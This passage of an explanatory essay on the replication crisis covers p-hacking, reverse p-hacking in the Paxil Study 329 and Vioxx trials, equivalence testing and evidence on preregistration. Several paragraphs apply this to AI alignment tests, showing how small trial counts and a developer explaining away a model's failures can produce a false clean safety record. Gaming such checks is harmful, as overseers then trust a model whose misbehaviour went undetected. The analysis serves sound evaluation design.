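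The drop in this example has three common causes: the studies have low power, journals select the significant ones, and the replications regress to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. P-hacking would add to the exaggeration, but someone who saw only the original figure and the replication could not tell how much of the drop it caused.

Some of these replications would also fail outright even though the effect is real. With 545 people, a true correlation of 0.10 would fail to reach significance about a third of the time. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6% for their replications, but that is the power to detect effects as large as those originally reported. If those were exaggerated, the real power was lower.

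Tyner and colleagues also ask how much of the regression to the mean they caused by replicating only positive claims. They counted every claim in a subsample of 200 papers, and 2,747 of the 3,066 were significant, so they could have excluded only about one claim in ten. Most of the selection had already happened when authors decided what to report and journals decided what to print.

The remaining possibility is that the original and the replication are both right, because the effect differs between times, places or groups of people. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and it is not obvious which choice would make it the same study.

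Researchers often cite differences like these to defend a finding that failed to replicate, so readers are right to be wary of them. But SCORE's own results provide some evidence for them. If none of the 164 papers had described a real effect, chance alone would have produced about four significant replications in the wrong direction, but there were 16. False positives can't easily explain that many, although errors in the statistical models might.

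A successful replication also doesn't prove that the original interpretation of the finding was correct. A badly worded question that misled people the first time will probably mislead people again.

### Were most of the hypotheses false from the start?

A field can have a poor replication record even if its researchers do nothing wrong. In scientists' defence, the philosopher Alexander Bird argues that if most of the hypotheses a field tests are false, many of its significant results will be false positives, even if researchers keep their error rate to 5%. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had already made this arithmetic famous in 2005, when he argued that more than half of published findings were probably false.

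The following table compares two imaginary fields that each test 1,000 hypotheses with 80% power. In one, the researchers don't p-hack, but their hypotheses are unlikely to be true. In the other, the hypotheses are more likely to be true, but the researchers p-hack enough to raise their false-positive rate to 20%, about what they would get from two or three of the choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated.

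| | Honest field, long shots | P-hacking field, better ideas |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 60 | 200 |
| True hypotheses with a significant result | 48 | 160 |
| False hypotheses | 940 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| False hypotheses with a significant result | 47 | 160 |
| Share of significant results that are true | 51% | 50% |

If someone replicated the significant results with very large samples, about half would hold up in either field. We therefore can't use a replication rate near 50%, like SCORE's, to tell which kind of field we are looking at.

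Bird's argument is strong, though limited, and in some fields a low replication rate may even be healthy. Tyner and colleagues write, "The problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence." They point out that researchers who take risks on unlikely ideas should expect many false leads and an occasional big reward, and that nobody knows the best replication rate.

But even if researchers in the honest field never p-hack, somebody is suppressing null results on a huge scale. Only 95 of the field's 1,000 studies get significant results. If nine out of ten published results are significant, as in the papers that Tyner and colleagues counted, its journals can print only about 11 of the other 905, and nearly 900 studies go unpublished. If Nelson and colleagues are right that few failed studies end up in file drawers, the p-hacking field is the more realistic of the two, though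 about 640 of its studies would also have to go unpublished.

A little evidence suggests that readers can tell which hypotheses were unlikely to be true from the start. The Center for Open Science reports that two groups of human forecasters predicted with 76% and 78% accuracy whether SCORE's claims would replicate. They may have been judging the hypotheses' plausibility or reacting to small samples and p-values just under .05, so this evidence is inconclusive too.

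The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. In the p-hacking field, researchers who chose their analyses in advance could bring the false-positive rate back to 5%. That would leave 40 false positives instead of 160, and four-fifths of their significant results would be true. The same reform would change nothing in the honest field, where researchers would need a stricter threshold, more replication before believing a result, or better ideas about what to test.

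## Can flexibility also produce a false finding of no harm?

The p-hacking described so far makes people see effects that don't exist. But researchers p-hack to get the result they want, and sometimes they want a non-significant one, as would a developer who hopes her model will pass an alignment test. *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term reverse p-hacking for using researcher degrees of freedom to reach a result such as "no difference" or "no harm".

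### Checks that should fail one time in twenty

Chuard and colleagues looked for reverse p-hacking in tests where the expected rate of significant results is known. Suppose a biologist gives testosterone to randomly chosen male animals to see whether it helps them find mates. Large males often attract more females, so she checks whether the treated and untreated males differ in size. Even with proper randomisation, chance will produce a significant difference in 5% of such checks. But a reviewer may treat that difference as a flaw in the experiment, so she has a reason to hope she doesn't find one.

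Chuard and colleagues reviewed 1,805 articles published in three leading behavioural ecology journals between 1990 and 2018, and found 250 with usable checks of this kind. At least 5% of these (12 or 13 articles) should have contained a significant difference, but only four (1.6%) did. Chance would produce a shortfall this large about once in 200 times (p = .005). The 5% figure is a low estimate, because the 250 articles contained 510 checks, and extra checks raise an article's chance of a false positive.

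A biologist who finds an unwelcome difference in body size can leave the check out of her article, which is selective reporting, or drop a few animals until the difference is no longer significant, which is reverse p-hacking. Chuard and colleagues preregistered a test to distinguish the two. If biologists drop animals only until the p-value passes .05, many p-values should fall just above it. The team compared the number of p-values between .05 and .10 with the number between .10 and .15 and found no such excess. There were too few p-values between .05 and .10, as well as below .05.

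They think selective reporting is the simplest explanation, since leaving out a result takes less work than changing it. They estimated that up to 371 other studies had measured a variable of this kind without reporting a test on it, although they call that count subjective. But they couldn't rule out reverse p-hacking. Dropping animals might push a p-value well past .10, and many authors wrote only "all NS" (not significant) or "P > 0.05", so the exact values that might have formed a cluster are missing.

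Unequal groups probably did little damage. Chuard and colleagues doubt that they affect the interpretation of recent studies, because biologists now usually correct for variables like body size. In a drug trial, however, the unwelcome difference between groups may be an injury to patients.

### How a trial lost its suicidal patients

In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and his colleagues published the results of Study 329, an eight-week trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. The patients took paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. Keller and colleagues concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective at this age. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalysed the trial from the manufacturer's records and concluded that paroxetine was neither safe nor effective for these patients.

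The claim that paroxetine worked looks like ordinary p-hacking. Scores on a depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter. The only significant results in the 2001 article came from four outcomes that weren't in the protocol. The company, SmithKline Beecham (now GSK), maintained that it had chosen them before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for proof and didn't get it.

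With harms, the same freedom made a difference shrink. The table shows three counts of the patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour.

| Who counted | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues, 2001 | 5 | 1 | .21 |
| The company's internal report | 7 | 1 | .07 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 2 | .02 |

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts. Le Noury and colleagues calculated none, because they know of no valid way to interpret significance tests of harms in a trial like this. But the p-values show that the difference in a single trial can be significant or far from significant, depending on how the harms are counted.

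Much of the gap comes from how the company coded events. The protocol didn't specify a dictionary of medical terms, and the company used its own system. That system classed most suicidal events as "emotional lability", so a doctor who looked for suicide in a table of side effects wouldn't have found it.

Keller and colleagues also listed only the side effects that affected at least 5% of patients. This cutoff can hide a problem that affects more than 10% of patients if the problem is recorded as "agitation" in some patients, "nervousness" in others and "anxiety" in the rest, and no single label reaches 5%.

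Lumping events together can hide a harm, just as splitting them can. The 2001 article put psychiatric side effects in a "nervous system" category with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. That category had 115 events with paroxetine and 65 with the placebo. Without the headaches and dizziness, the counts were 61 and 15, so paroxetine had about four times as many events as the placebo instead of less than twice as many.

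The count of harms also depended on when it stopped. Patients came off their drug gradually over one to two and a half weeks, and the company assigned events from that period to a later phase of the study. Le Noury and colleagues counted those events with the rest, and found 15 psychiatric events in patients coming off paroxetine and one in patients coming off the placebo.

Finally, the doctors running the trial judged whether the drug had caused each event. Eleven patients on paroxetine had a serious adverse event, compared with two on the placebo, but the doctors blamed paroxetine for only one of the eleven. A doctor who sees one suicidal teenager can easily blame the depression. Only a comparison between the groups can show that the drug is responsible, and judging each case separately ignores that comparison.

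Le Noury and colleagues also had to make choices. They acknowledge that other reasonable coding would give different figures, and name three cases that others might code differently. They read the full files of only 93 patients, mostly those who had left the trial early. One of the researchers had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and lawyers in a class action over Study 329 had paid another for his expertise. But the team coded the events without knowing which treatment each patient had taken, and published their data so that others could recode it. Some of the faults they found didn't favour the drug. In the files they read, the company had failed to transfer about 14% of the paroxetine patients' adverse events to its listings, and 13% of the placebo patients'.

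GSK said in 2013 that the original article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false or misleading. They may have held those views honestly. But in 2012 the company had agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting Paxil for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journal did not attach a warning to the article until 2025. In March 2026, a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking the article's retraction because the plaintiff had no standing to sue. The journal's own review was still open that April.

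### Three heart attacks after the cut-off

Merck sold rofecoxib (Vioxx) as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. To show this, it ran the VIGOR trial, which compared the drug with an older painkiller, naproxen, in more than 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Patients on rofecoxib had fewer serious stomach and gut problems, but 17 had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen.

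In *Expression of Concern* (2005), the journal's editors Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen revealed that the article had omitted three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib, which brought the true figure for the drug to 20. At least two of the article's authors had known about the three heart attacks for four and a half months before publication.

Merck replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a "pre-specified cutoff date" (Los Angeles Times, 2005). Thomas Schnitzer, an investigator on the trial, told Pharm Exec that an independent safety board had set the date. This defence is hard to dismiss because fixing a cut-off in advance normally protects against p-hacking. Here it gave the authors a reason not to mention heart attacks they knew about. Curfman answered that they should have sent the journal an update. A plan can fix the main analysis and still leave authors free to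 report other data.

Leaving out these heart attacks did less to hide the danger than this dispute suggests. Adding them raises the relative risk (the rate with rofecoxib divided by the rate with naproxen) from 4.25 to 5, and either number should have worried readers. But the article gave percentages instead of counts, and it presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could refute this from its data. Still, if rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen must have prevented about four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

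The omission mattered more in a subgroup. The paper separated the few patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts from everyone else. Among everyone else, it reported nine heart attacks with rofecoxib and four with naproxen, which isn't a significant difference, and it concluded that the risk differed between the two groups of patients. Curfman and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. All three missing heart attacks were among the patients who didn't need aspirin, which makes the count 12 to 4. A tripled risk isn't reassuring, even though the difference still falls just short of significance.

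The original nine-to-four result should not have reassured anyone either. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of relative risks reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.63 to 10.02. Rofecoxib might therefore have reduced heart attacks in these patients by about a third or increased them tenfold.

Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial found that heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems were nearly twice as common among its users as in the placebo group. By then more than 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026).

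Researchers also chose a convenient cutoff when they reported a trial of celecoxib, a drug of the same class. They reported that it caused fewer ulcers than other painkillers after six months. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that they already had the twelve-month results, which showed no advantage.

### Why it is cheap to find nothing

Noise makes it easier to report no effect, because a pattern has to stand out from the noise to be reported as an effect. A researcher who wants to report no effect may therefore not need any flexibility at all.

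Study 329 was sized to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in depression scores. Suicidal behaviour is much rarer than a change in mood, so the same number of patients gives a far weaker test of it. If a drug raises the rate of suicidal behaviour from 1% to 5%, a trial with 90 patients in each group has only about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference. The other 85% of the time, the company can truthfully say that it found no significant difference. One small, honestly run trial can therefore produce a false negative more often than the imaginary researcher of Simmons and colleagues got a false positive using all four kinds of flexibility.

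Alignment tests have the same weakness. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it never misbehaves in 200 independent trials is (1 − p)^200. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 13%, so about one in eight such models would pass without a single failure.

A perfect record also rules out some failure rates. By convention, we reject any rate that would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time. The cutoff is the failure rate p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. It is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 clean trials, the cutoff is 3/200, or 1.5%. A model that fails at that rate would misbehave about 15,000 times in a million tasks. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 clean trials, and for one in 10,000, about 30,000.

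These figures assume the trials are independent and resemble the situations the model will meet in use. If the 200 trials are small variations on ten scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten clean trials rule out only failure rates above 26%. The figures also assume that the developer tests one model once, with no chance to retrain it and test it again.

Flexibility makes a weak test even less likely to detect misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in 2% of trials, it has less than a 2% chance of getting through 200 trials without a failure. But the developer may read the transcript of each failure and find a reason to set it aside. Perhaps the instructions were ambiguous in one trial, and the model seemed confused rather than dishonest in another. If she can explain away up to two failures, the chance of a clean report rises to 24%. Each excuse may be reasonable,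 just as "emotional lability" was a medical term that someone could defend. But nobody reads the successful transcripts as closely to check whether any should have counted as failures.

### How to show that something is absent

A non-significant result can't show that a harm is absent, because an ordinary test starts by assuming that there is none. In equivalence testing, the researcher decides in advance on a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. Her null hypothesis is that the true effect is at least that big, and she can call it negligible only if the data reject this.

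In a comparison of two drugs, she usually tests against a difference of that size in each direction, and both tests must be significant. At the .05 level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. Regulators use this method for generic medicines, requiring the manufacturer to show that the 90% interval for the ratio of the two products' average blood levels lies between 80% and 125%. If the manufacturer collects too little data, the interval is too wide and the generic fails.

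When only an increase matters, as with harm, the researcher needs just one of the two tests. Suppose the developer considers a 1% failure rate unacceptable. A model that bad would pass all 200 trials 13% of the time, so her p-value is .13 and she can't claim to have ruled it out. With 299 clean trials, the p-value falls just below .05 and she can. The rofecoxib subgroup data could not have passed this kind of test. If the margin had been a 50% increase in heart attacks, the interval would have had to end below 1.5, but it went up to 10.

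Equivalence testing removes the advantage of a small sample, but researchers can still make other choices that produce a false finding of no harm. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can make it wide enough for the result to pass. If a company codes suicidal behaviour and headaches in the same category, the groups will look more alike, which makes equivalence easier to show. When the test is of an absolute failure rate, each failure the developer excludes also makes it easier to pass.

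### Replicators' degrees of freedom

Researchers who repeat other people's studies may also hope for a null result, or at least get credit for one. After Bem's paper, null results from replications became easier to publish. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* (2025) says this was partly because psychologists stopped expecting replicators to explain why their findings differed from the original, since the original might have been a false positive.

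Christopher Bryan, David Yeager and Joseph O'Brien argued in 2019 that "replicator degrees of freedom" make it far too easy to publish a misleading failure to replicate while appearing to follow strict standards. A replicator can choose a setting where the effect is likely to be weak, or an analysis that obscures it. They thought preregistration was not an adequate safeguard.

Their example was a dispute about voter turnout. In 2011 Bryan and other psychologists reported that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points. The political scientist Alan Gerber and his colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and found no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalysed Gerber's data and concluded that the original finding had replicated.

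Bryan was defending his own work, and anyone who reanalyses a failed replication has as much freedom to find an effect as the replicators had to miss one. Gerber and two colleagues had also run another experiment, published in 2018, to address complaints about the earlier one's setting, and again found no effect. The claim that a change of wording produced an 11-point increase was always surprising, and the voting case is a weak example to support the argument.

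The argument doesn't depend on that case, because *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* also lists a flawed design among the reasons a replication can miss a real effect. The replication team hired independent laboratories so that nobody doing the experiments had a stake in the answer. They admit that a sceptic could still say a replication failed because the laboratories lacked the original team's skills. Kekecs and colleagues left less room for that complaint when they repeated Bem's experiment, because believers and doubters had agreed on the design.

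## Has preregistration worked?

If preregistration prevents p-hacking, researchers who preregister should report fewer positive results, and fewer of their p-values should fall just below .05. Several teams have looked for these signs, and their findings range from a sharp drop in positive results to no change. None of the teams could randomly assign researchers to preregister, and careful researchers may be more likely to preregister and also do better work in other ways.

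### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found the biggest drop. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the trial's main measure of success. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

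All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Registration fits the drop in positive results better than the alternatives Kaplan and Irvin could check. Investigators used placebos about as often before 2000 as after. Drug companies had contributed to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more common.

In 12 of the 25 registered trials, investigators found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have presented that measure as the main result, they might have claimed success in about half the trials, which is close to the old rate.

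The main weakness is that the registered trials were exactly the ones after 2000, so anything else that changed around then could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin mention that ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration was the cause.

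Later trials also measured different outcomes. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. This can't fully explain the fall in positive results, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

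The timing of registration is a more serious problem. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry appeared before its results did. But 18 of the 25 trials had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. The registry also initially required no information about the primary outcome, according to the philosopher Maziarz in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* (2026). So if anything held the investigators in many of these trials to one outcome from the start, it was probably their protocol or their funder.

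### A registration number without a plan

Economists can register a randomised trial by filling in a short form. They may also attach a pre-analysis plan, a detailed statement of how they will analyse the data, but only about half do. A reader who sees a registration number in an article can't tell from it whether the trial had a plan.

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined preregistration and pre-analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles that reported randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these trials, 83 were registered before they ended, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without.

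The team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the size of the estimate divided by its standard error. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of .05. Results wouldn't naturally bunch just above 1.96, so a surplus there suggests that researchers have adjusted their analyses to reach the threshold (p-hacking) or that journals have favored results that reached it (publication bias). A caliper test detects such a surplus by comparing the number of results in narrow bands on either side of the threshold. It can't separate p-hacking from publication bias, and it misses any p-hacking that moves a result well past the threshold.

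Registration alone made almost no difference. Near the threshold, results from registered trials were two percentage points less likely to be significant than results from unregistered ones, a difference well within the range of chance (p = .45). But among registered trials, near-threshold results were about ten points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that in trials with a plan, significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as other results, compared with 2.09 times in trials registered without one.

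This is the best evidence that a binding plan does something that registration alone doesn't, but it's still thin. The ten-point gap appears at the .05 threshold and disappears at .10. The researchers had preregistered their study but not this part of it, which they call exploratory. They also report in a footnote that trials with a plan had no significant advantage over unregistered trials. If plans prevent p-hacking, trials with a plan should do better than both other groups. Perhaps economists who register without a plan differ from their colleagues in some other way, for instance because they register only to satisfy a journal.

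"Before they ended" is also a generous definition of preregistration. Only 29 of the 83 trials had an entry before they started.

### Two answers from psychology

Psychologists normally include an analysis plan when they preregister, so the effect of preregistration should be easier to see in their field. In 2019 Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz reported that 64% of preregistered studies had a positive main result, compared with 79% of other studies. The median effect size was a correlation of 0.16 in the preregistered studies and 0.36 in the others.

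Five years later, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 that weren't and found almost no difference in how often results were positive. The average was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were a little smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 compared with 0.36), but that difference could easily be chance. There were clear differences in planning and sample size. Of the preregistered studies, 55% had used a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs, compared with 23% of the others. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116.

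Part of the disagreement comes from which studies each team compared. Schäfer and Schwarz included Registered Reports, which guard against publication bias as well as p-hacking, while van den Akker and colleagues left them out. Schäfer and Schwarz also drew their comparison studies from across psychology, so some of the gap they found may reflect differences between subfields. Van den Akker's team matched each preregistered article with a comparison article from the same year that cited many of the same works.

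Even with the better matching, the null result isn't conclusive, because the team had to count positive results differently in the two groups. In the preregistered studies, they counted the results for the hypotheses in the plan. The other studies had no plan, so they counted nearly everything in the results section, including minor tests that the authors may not have cared about. Researchers who count only a paper's main hypothesis usually find that between 79% and 96% of ordinary psychology studies succeed. The figure of 68% is therefore suspiciously low, and counting both groups the same way might have revealed a gap.

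The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a real one. The confidence interval for preregistered studies in this comparison runs from about 55% to 79%, so a drop of 13 points would fit the data. Schäfer and Schwarz had found a drop of 15 points.

The share of positive results is a poor measure of p-hacking when sample sizes differ. Suppose two laboratories each test 100 hypotheses, half of them true. The first uses small samples and p-hacks, and gets 32 true positives and 10 false ones. The second preregisters and uses large samples, and gets 40 true positives and two or three false ones. Both report about 42 positive results, but the first laboratory's are about four times as likely to be false. Van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size and still found no difference, but they describe the check as crude.

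If anything, the preregistered studies in their sample should have had better plans than most. Many had won $1,000 in a competition to promote preregistration. Data Colada, the blog of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, pointed out in a criticism of another study that plans from this competition had been selected for how informative they were. (The bloggers run AsPredicted, and the study they were criticising had compared its form with a rival's.)

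*Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a newer review, again found a gap. It covers 515 studies that looked for links between people's brains and their psychology. Of the preregistered studies, 81% had at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest, and here the preregistered studies' samples were no larger. But only 26 studies were preregistered, so the 81% represents 21 studies. Three of the 26 were replications, which are more likely to fail anyway.

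### A registry that reads the plans

Parapsychology offers a cleaner test of preregistration than most fields do, provided that psychic powers don't exist. In that case about 5% of hypotheses should succeed by chance, and any excess measures how much has gone wrong in the research.

Since 2012, the Koestler Parapsychology Unit at the University of Edinburgh has run a registry for parapsychology experiments. Its administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, and they have sent almost every one back for revision. Once testing has started, the researchers can't change the plan or withdraw it from public view. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) compared the results of registered experiments with those of unregistered experiments from the same journals and years. The data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in the registered experiments and 95 of 204 (46.6%) in the unregistered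 ones. At least one hypothesis was supported in 33% of the registered experiments, compared with 63% of the unregistered ones.

This is a large difference, but the two groups entered the sample differently. Researchers could post a registered study's results on the registry's website even if no journal had published them, while the unregistered experiments were all published. Some of the gap is therefore publication bias that the registry avoided. Watt had also helped found the registry, and she and Wiseman did all the coding themselves. Their analysis was exploratory, so readers have to trust them in a way that preregistration is meant to make unnecessary.

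Even with a strict registry, the 16% rate is three times what chance would produce. Unposted results may explain some of the excess. The comparison had no results for 15 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies, and if those had tested as many hypotheses each as the others and failed every time, the rate would fall to about 12%. Preregistration also doesn't prevent faults such as poor randomisation or ways for participants to pick up the answer through their ordinary senses, which Wiseman and Watt suggest may have affected some experiments.

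Wiseman and Watt think scrutiny of the plans explains why they found a difference and van den Akker's team didn't. Most registries in psychology accept whatever researchers send them. Their explanation is plausible and fits the economists' result, but nobody has tested it by having some registries review plans and others not.

### Plans that leave the choice open

Many plans are too vague to rule anything out. Brodeur and colleagues found economists who had registered their main outcome as "female empowerment" or "business practices". A researcher with that plan can measure ten things, report whichever one improved, and truthfully say she had registered it. An AI developer who announced only that she would test a model for deception could do the same. Vague plans even look better in a simple compliance check. In articles with vague registrations, 74% of the estimates matched a registered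 outcome, compared with 68% in articles with specific ones.

A plan that looks specific can still leave room for p-hacking. Röseler (2025), in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking*, shows that this happens when a plan describes the analysis in words but doesn't include the code, even if the analysis is as simple as a correlation.

Suppose a preregistered plan reads, "We will test whether loneliness correlates with phone use, excluding outliers." The researcher can calculate the correlation from the raw numbers or from their ranks. She can define an outlier as anyone more than 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the mean. If some people skipped a question on the loneliness scale, she can drop them or average their other answers. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 analyses, all of which follow the plan. If she had preregistered her analysis code, she would have had to pick one, although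 she'd still need to write the code without looking at the data.

Researchers can't preregister decisions they don't know they are making. Maziarz describes a study in which observers followed a medical team through a preregistered trial in the Netherlands. The team made some decisions without considering any alternative, so it didn't think to register them. Gelman and Loken's forking paths also involve unnoticed choices, and a registration template with more fields would capture only some of them.

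### Departures that nobody mentions

Researchers also depart from their plans, which can be the right thing to do as long as they tell readers. If half the participants misunderstand a question, it would be silly to analyse their answers just because the plan said so. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, who defends preregistration, argues that a departure can make a conclusion more valid.

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without disclosing it. Aline Claesen and colleagues examined the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap* (Hilda Bastian, PLOS Blogs, 2024) summarises their findings. Only three of the 27 studies had either followed their plan completely or disclosed every departure. Some of the departures were trivial or debatable. But 14 studies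 included analyses that weren't in the plan, and only three of those disclosed this. Five left out results they had planned to report, and two of those disclosed the omission.

The badge was new then, and its first users may still have been learning how to use it. But the results from larger samples aren't much better. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 300 preregistrations with the articles that followed and found mismatches, often undisclosed, in the variables, the data collection, the statistical model and the criteria for drawing conclusions. In economics, about a third of the estimates in registered articles were for unregistered outcomes, and eight of the 83 articles included no registered outcomes.

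Medicine has had registries for longer, and its leading journals have endorsed reporting rules that require authors to declare any change of outcome. In 2015 Ben Goldacre and colleagues at the University of Oxford set up the COMPare project to see whether the journals enforced these rules. For six weeks they checked every new trial in five of the most prestigious medical journals, 67 in all, against its pre-trial protocol or, if they couldn't find one, its registry entry. On average, each article correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new.

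The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials, asking for a correction. The journals published 23 of the letters. Two of the five, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none. The editors of another, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, replied that early registry entries are often vague, out of date or wrong, so a mismatch needn't mean that the investigators had done anything improper. That is a fair point about individual trials, but if registry entries are that unreliable, readers can't use them to find out what the investigators had planned.

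COMPare showed that outsiders using a spreadsheet could find discrepancies that editors and peer reviewers at these journals had let through. It didn't show that authors switched outcomes to get better results, since the team counted every undeclared change, whether or not it made the results look better.

### The retraction of a success story

In November 2023, John Protzko and 16 colleagues, including Brian Nosek and Leif Nelson, two of the best-known reformers in psychology, published what looked like proof that the reforms worked. Four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects using large samples, preregistration and open methods, then repeated one another's experiments. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* reported that 86% of the replications had succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects, and credited the laboratories' "rigour-enhancing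 practices".

The paper stated that the team had preregistered all the analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer found no preregistration for the analysis behind the headline result. The team had originally planned to study the "decline effect" instead, a supposed tendency of findings to shrink with each repetition. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors cited the false statement about preregistration and also concluded that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data.

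The authors agreed to the retraction because the statement was wrong, but they rejected the editors' other criticisms. Their position has some merit. They had preregistered the tests of the 16 effects, and the headline figure is mostly a count of how many such tests succeeded, which leaves less room for p-hacking than in a typical psychology experiment. Also, nobody has shown that the 16 effects aren't real.

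A bigger problem than the missing plan was that no comparison laboratories had looked for new effects without the reforms. Even a flawless preregistration therefore couldn't have shown that the reforms were responsible for the 86%. Large samples alone would have helped a great deal. The episode does show that a claim of preregistration can't be relied on until someone checks the file. This claim was false, even though the team included experts on the subject and the paper had passed peer review at a leading journal.

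### Would perfect plans be enough?

Maziarz thinks preregistration would not solve the replication crisis even if every plan were complete and every researcher followed it. Journals would still reward surprising results, and results would still depend on small choices of design and analysis. He cites a count of nearly 7,000 ways to analyse one kind of brain-imaging experiment. A researcher who knows her field can often guess which choices will give a publishable answer and commit to them in advance, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking".

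For example, a company could enrol only the patients most likely to benefit from its drug. Or it could compare the drug with a plain sugar pill instead of a placebo that imitates the side effects, making it easier for patients to guess which they were taking. Once a positive result is published, other teams have a reason to preregister designs that might contradict it. The findings could conflict even if every study were honest and preregistered.

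He is right that preregistration doesn't change what journals want. But pre-hacking is much weaker than p-hacking. If a drug does nothing for anyone and the comparison is fair, no choice the researcher makes before seeing the data can raise her false-positive rate above 5%. She can only exploit effects that exist or build a bias into the design. A drug that helps a carefully selected group of patients does help them, and the mistake is to assume that it would help everyone else. The sugar pill is a bias in the design, but readers can see it.

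Maziarz's stronger point is about whole fields. If twenty teams all have perfect plans, one can still publish a false positive while the other 19 leave their null results unpublished. A public registry would at least let readers find those 19 studies.

Many defenders would say that this is what preregistration is for. Lakens thinks a plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, meaning how likely it was to expose a wrong prediction. It isn't supposed to bind researchers to a bad analysis or stop them from exploring their data. Tom Hardwicke and E.J. Wagenmakers argue that a plan reduces bias to the extent that it restricts the researcher, so even an incomplete one helps. Bastian complains that critics dismiss preregistration because it doesn't solve every problem by itself. She thinks a modest improvement would be enough to justify it, since most changes to journal policy achieve almost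 nothing.

Lakens adds that it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias, because so many plans are vague and so many researchers depart from them. That is a fair point about the theory, but someone deciding how far to trust a preregistered study needs to know how well preregistration works in practice, and vague plans are part of that practice.

The argument from visibility also depends on researchers registering most studies and on readers searching the registries. Clinical trial registries have done well here because nearly everyone registers their trials, so regulators and researchers can see which trials have unreported results. In the review of brain research, only 5% of studies were preregistered, and a registry with so few studies reveals very little about what is missing. People also often don't search the registries they have. At a workshop that Bastian attended,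 Nicholas DeVito reported that only 12% of systematic reviews in anaesthesiology had included a search of trial registries, even though systematic reviews are meant to find all the evidence on a question.

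## Have Registered Reports and other remedies worked better?

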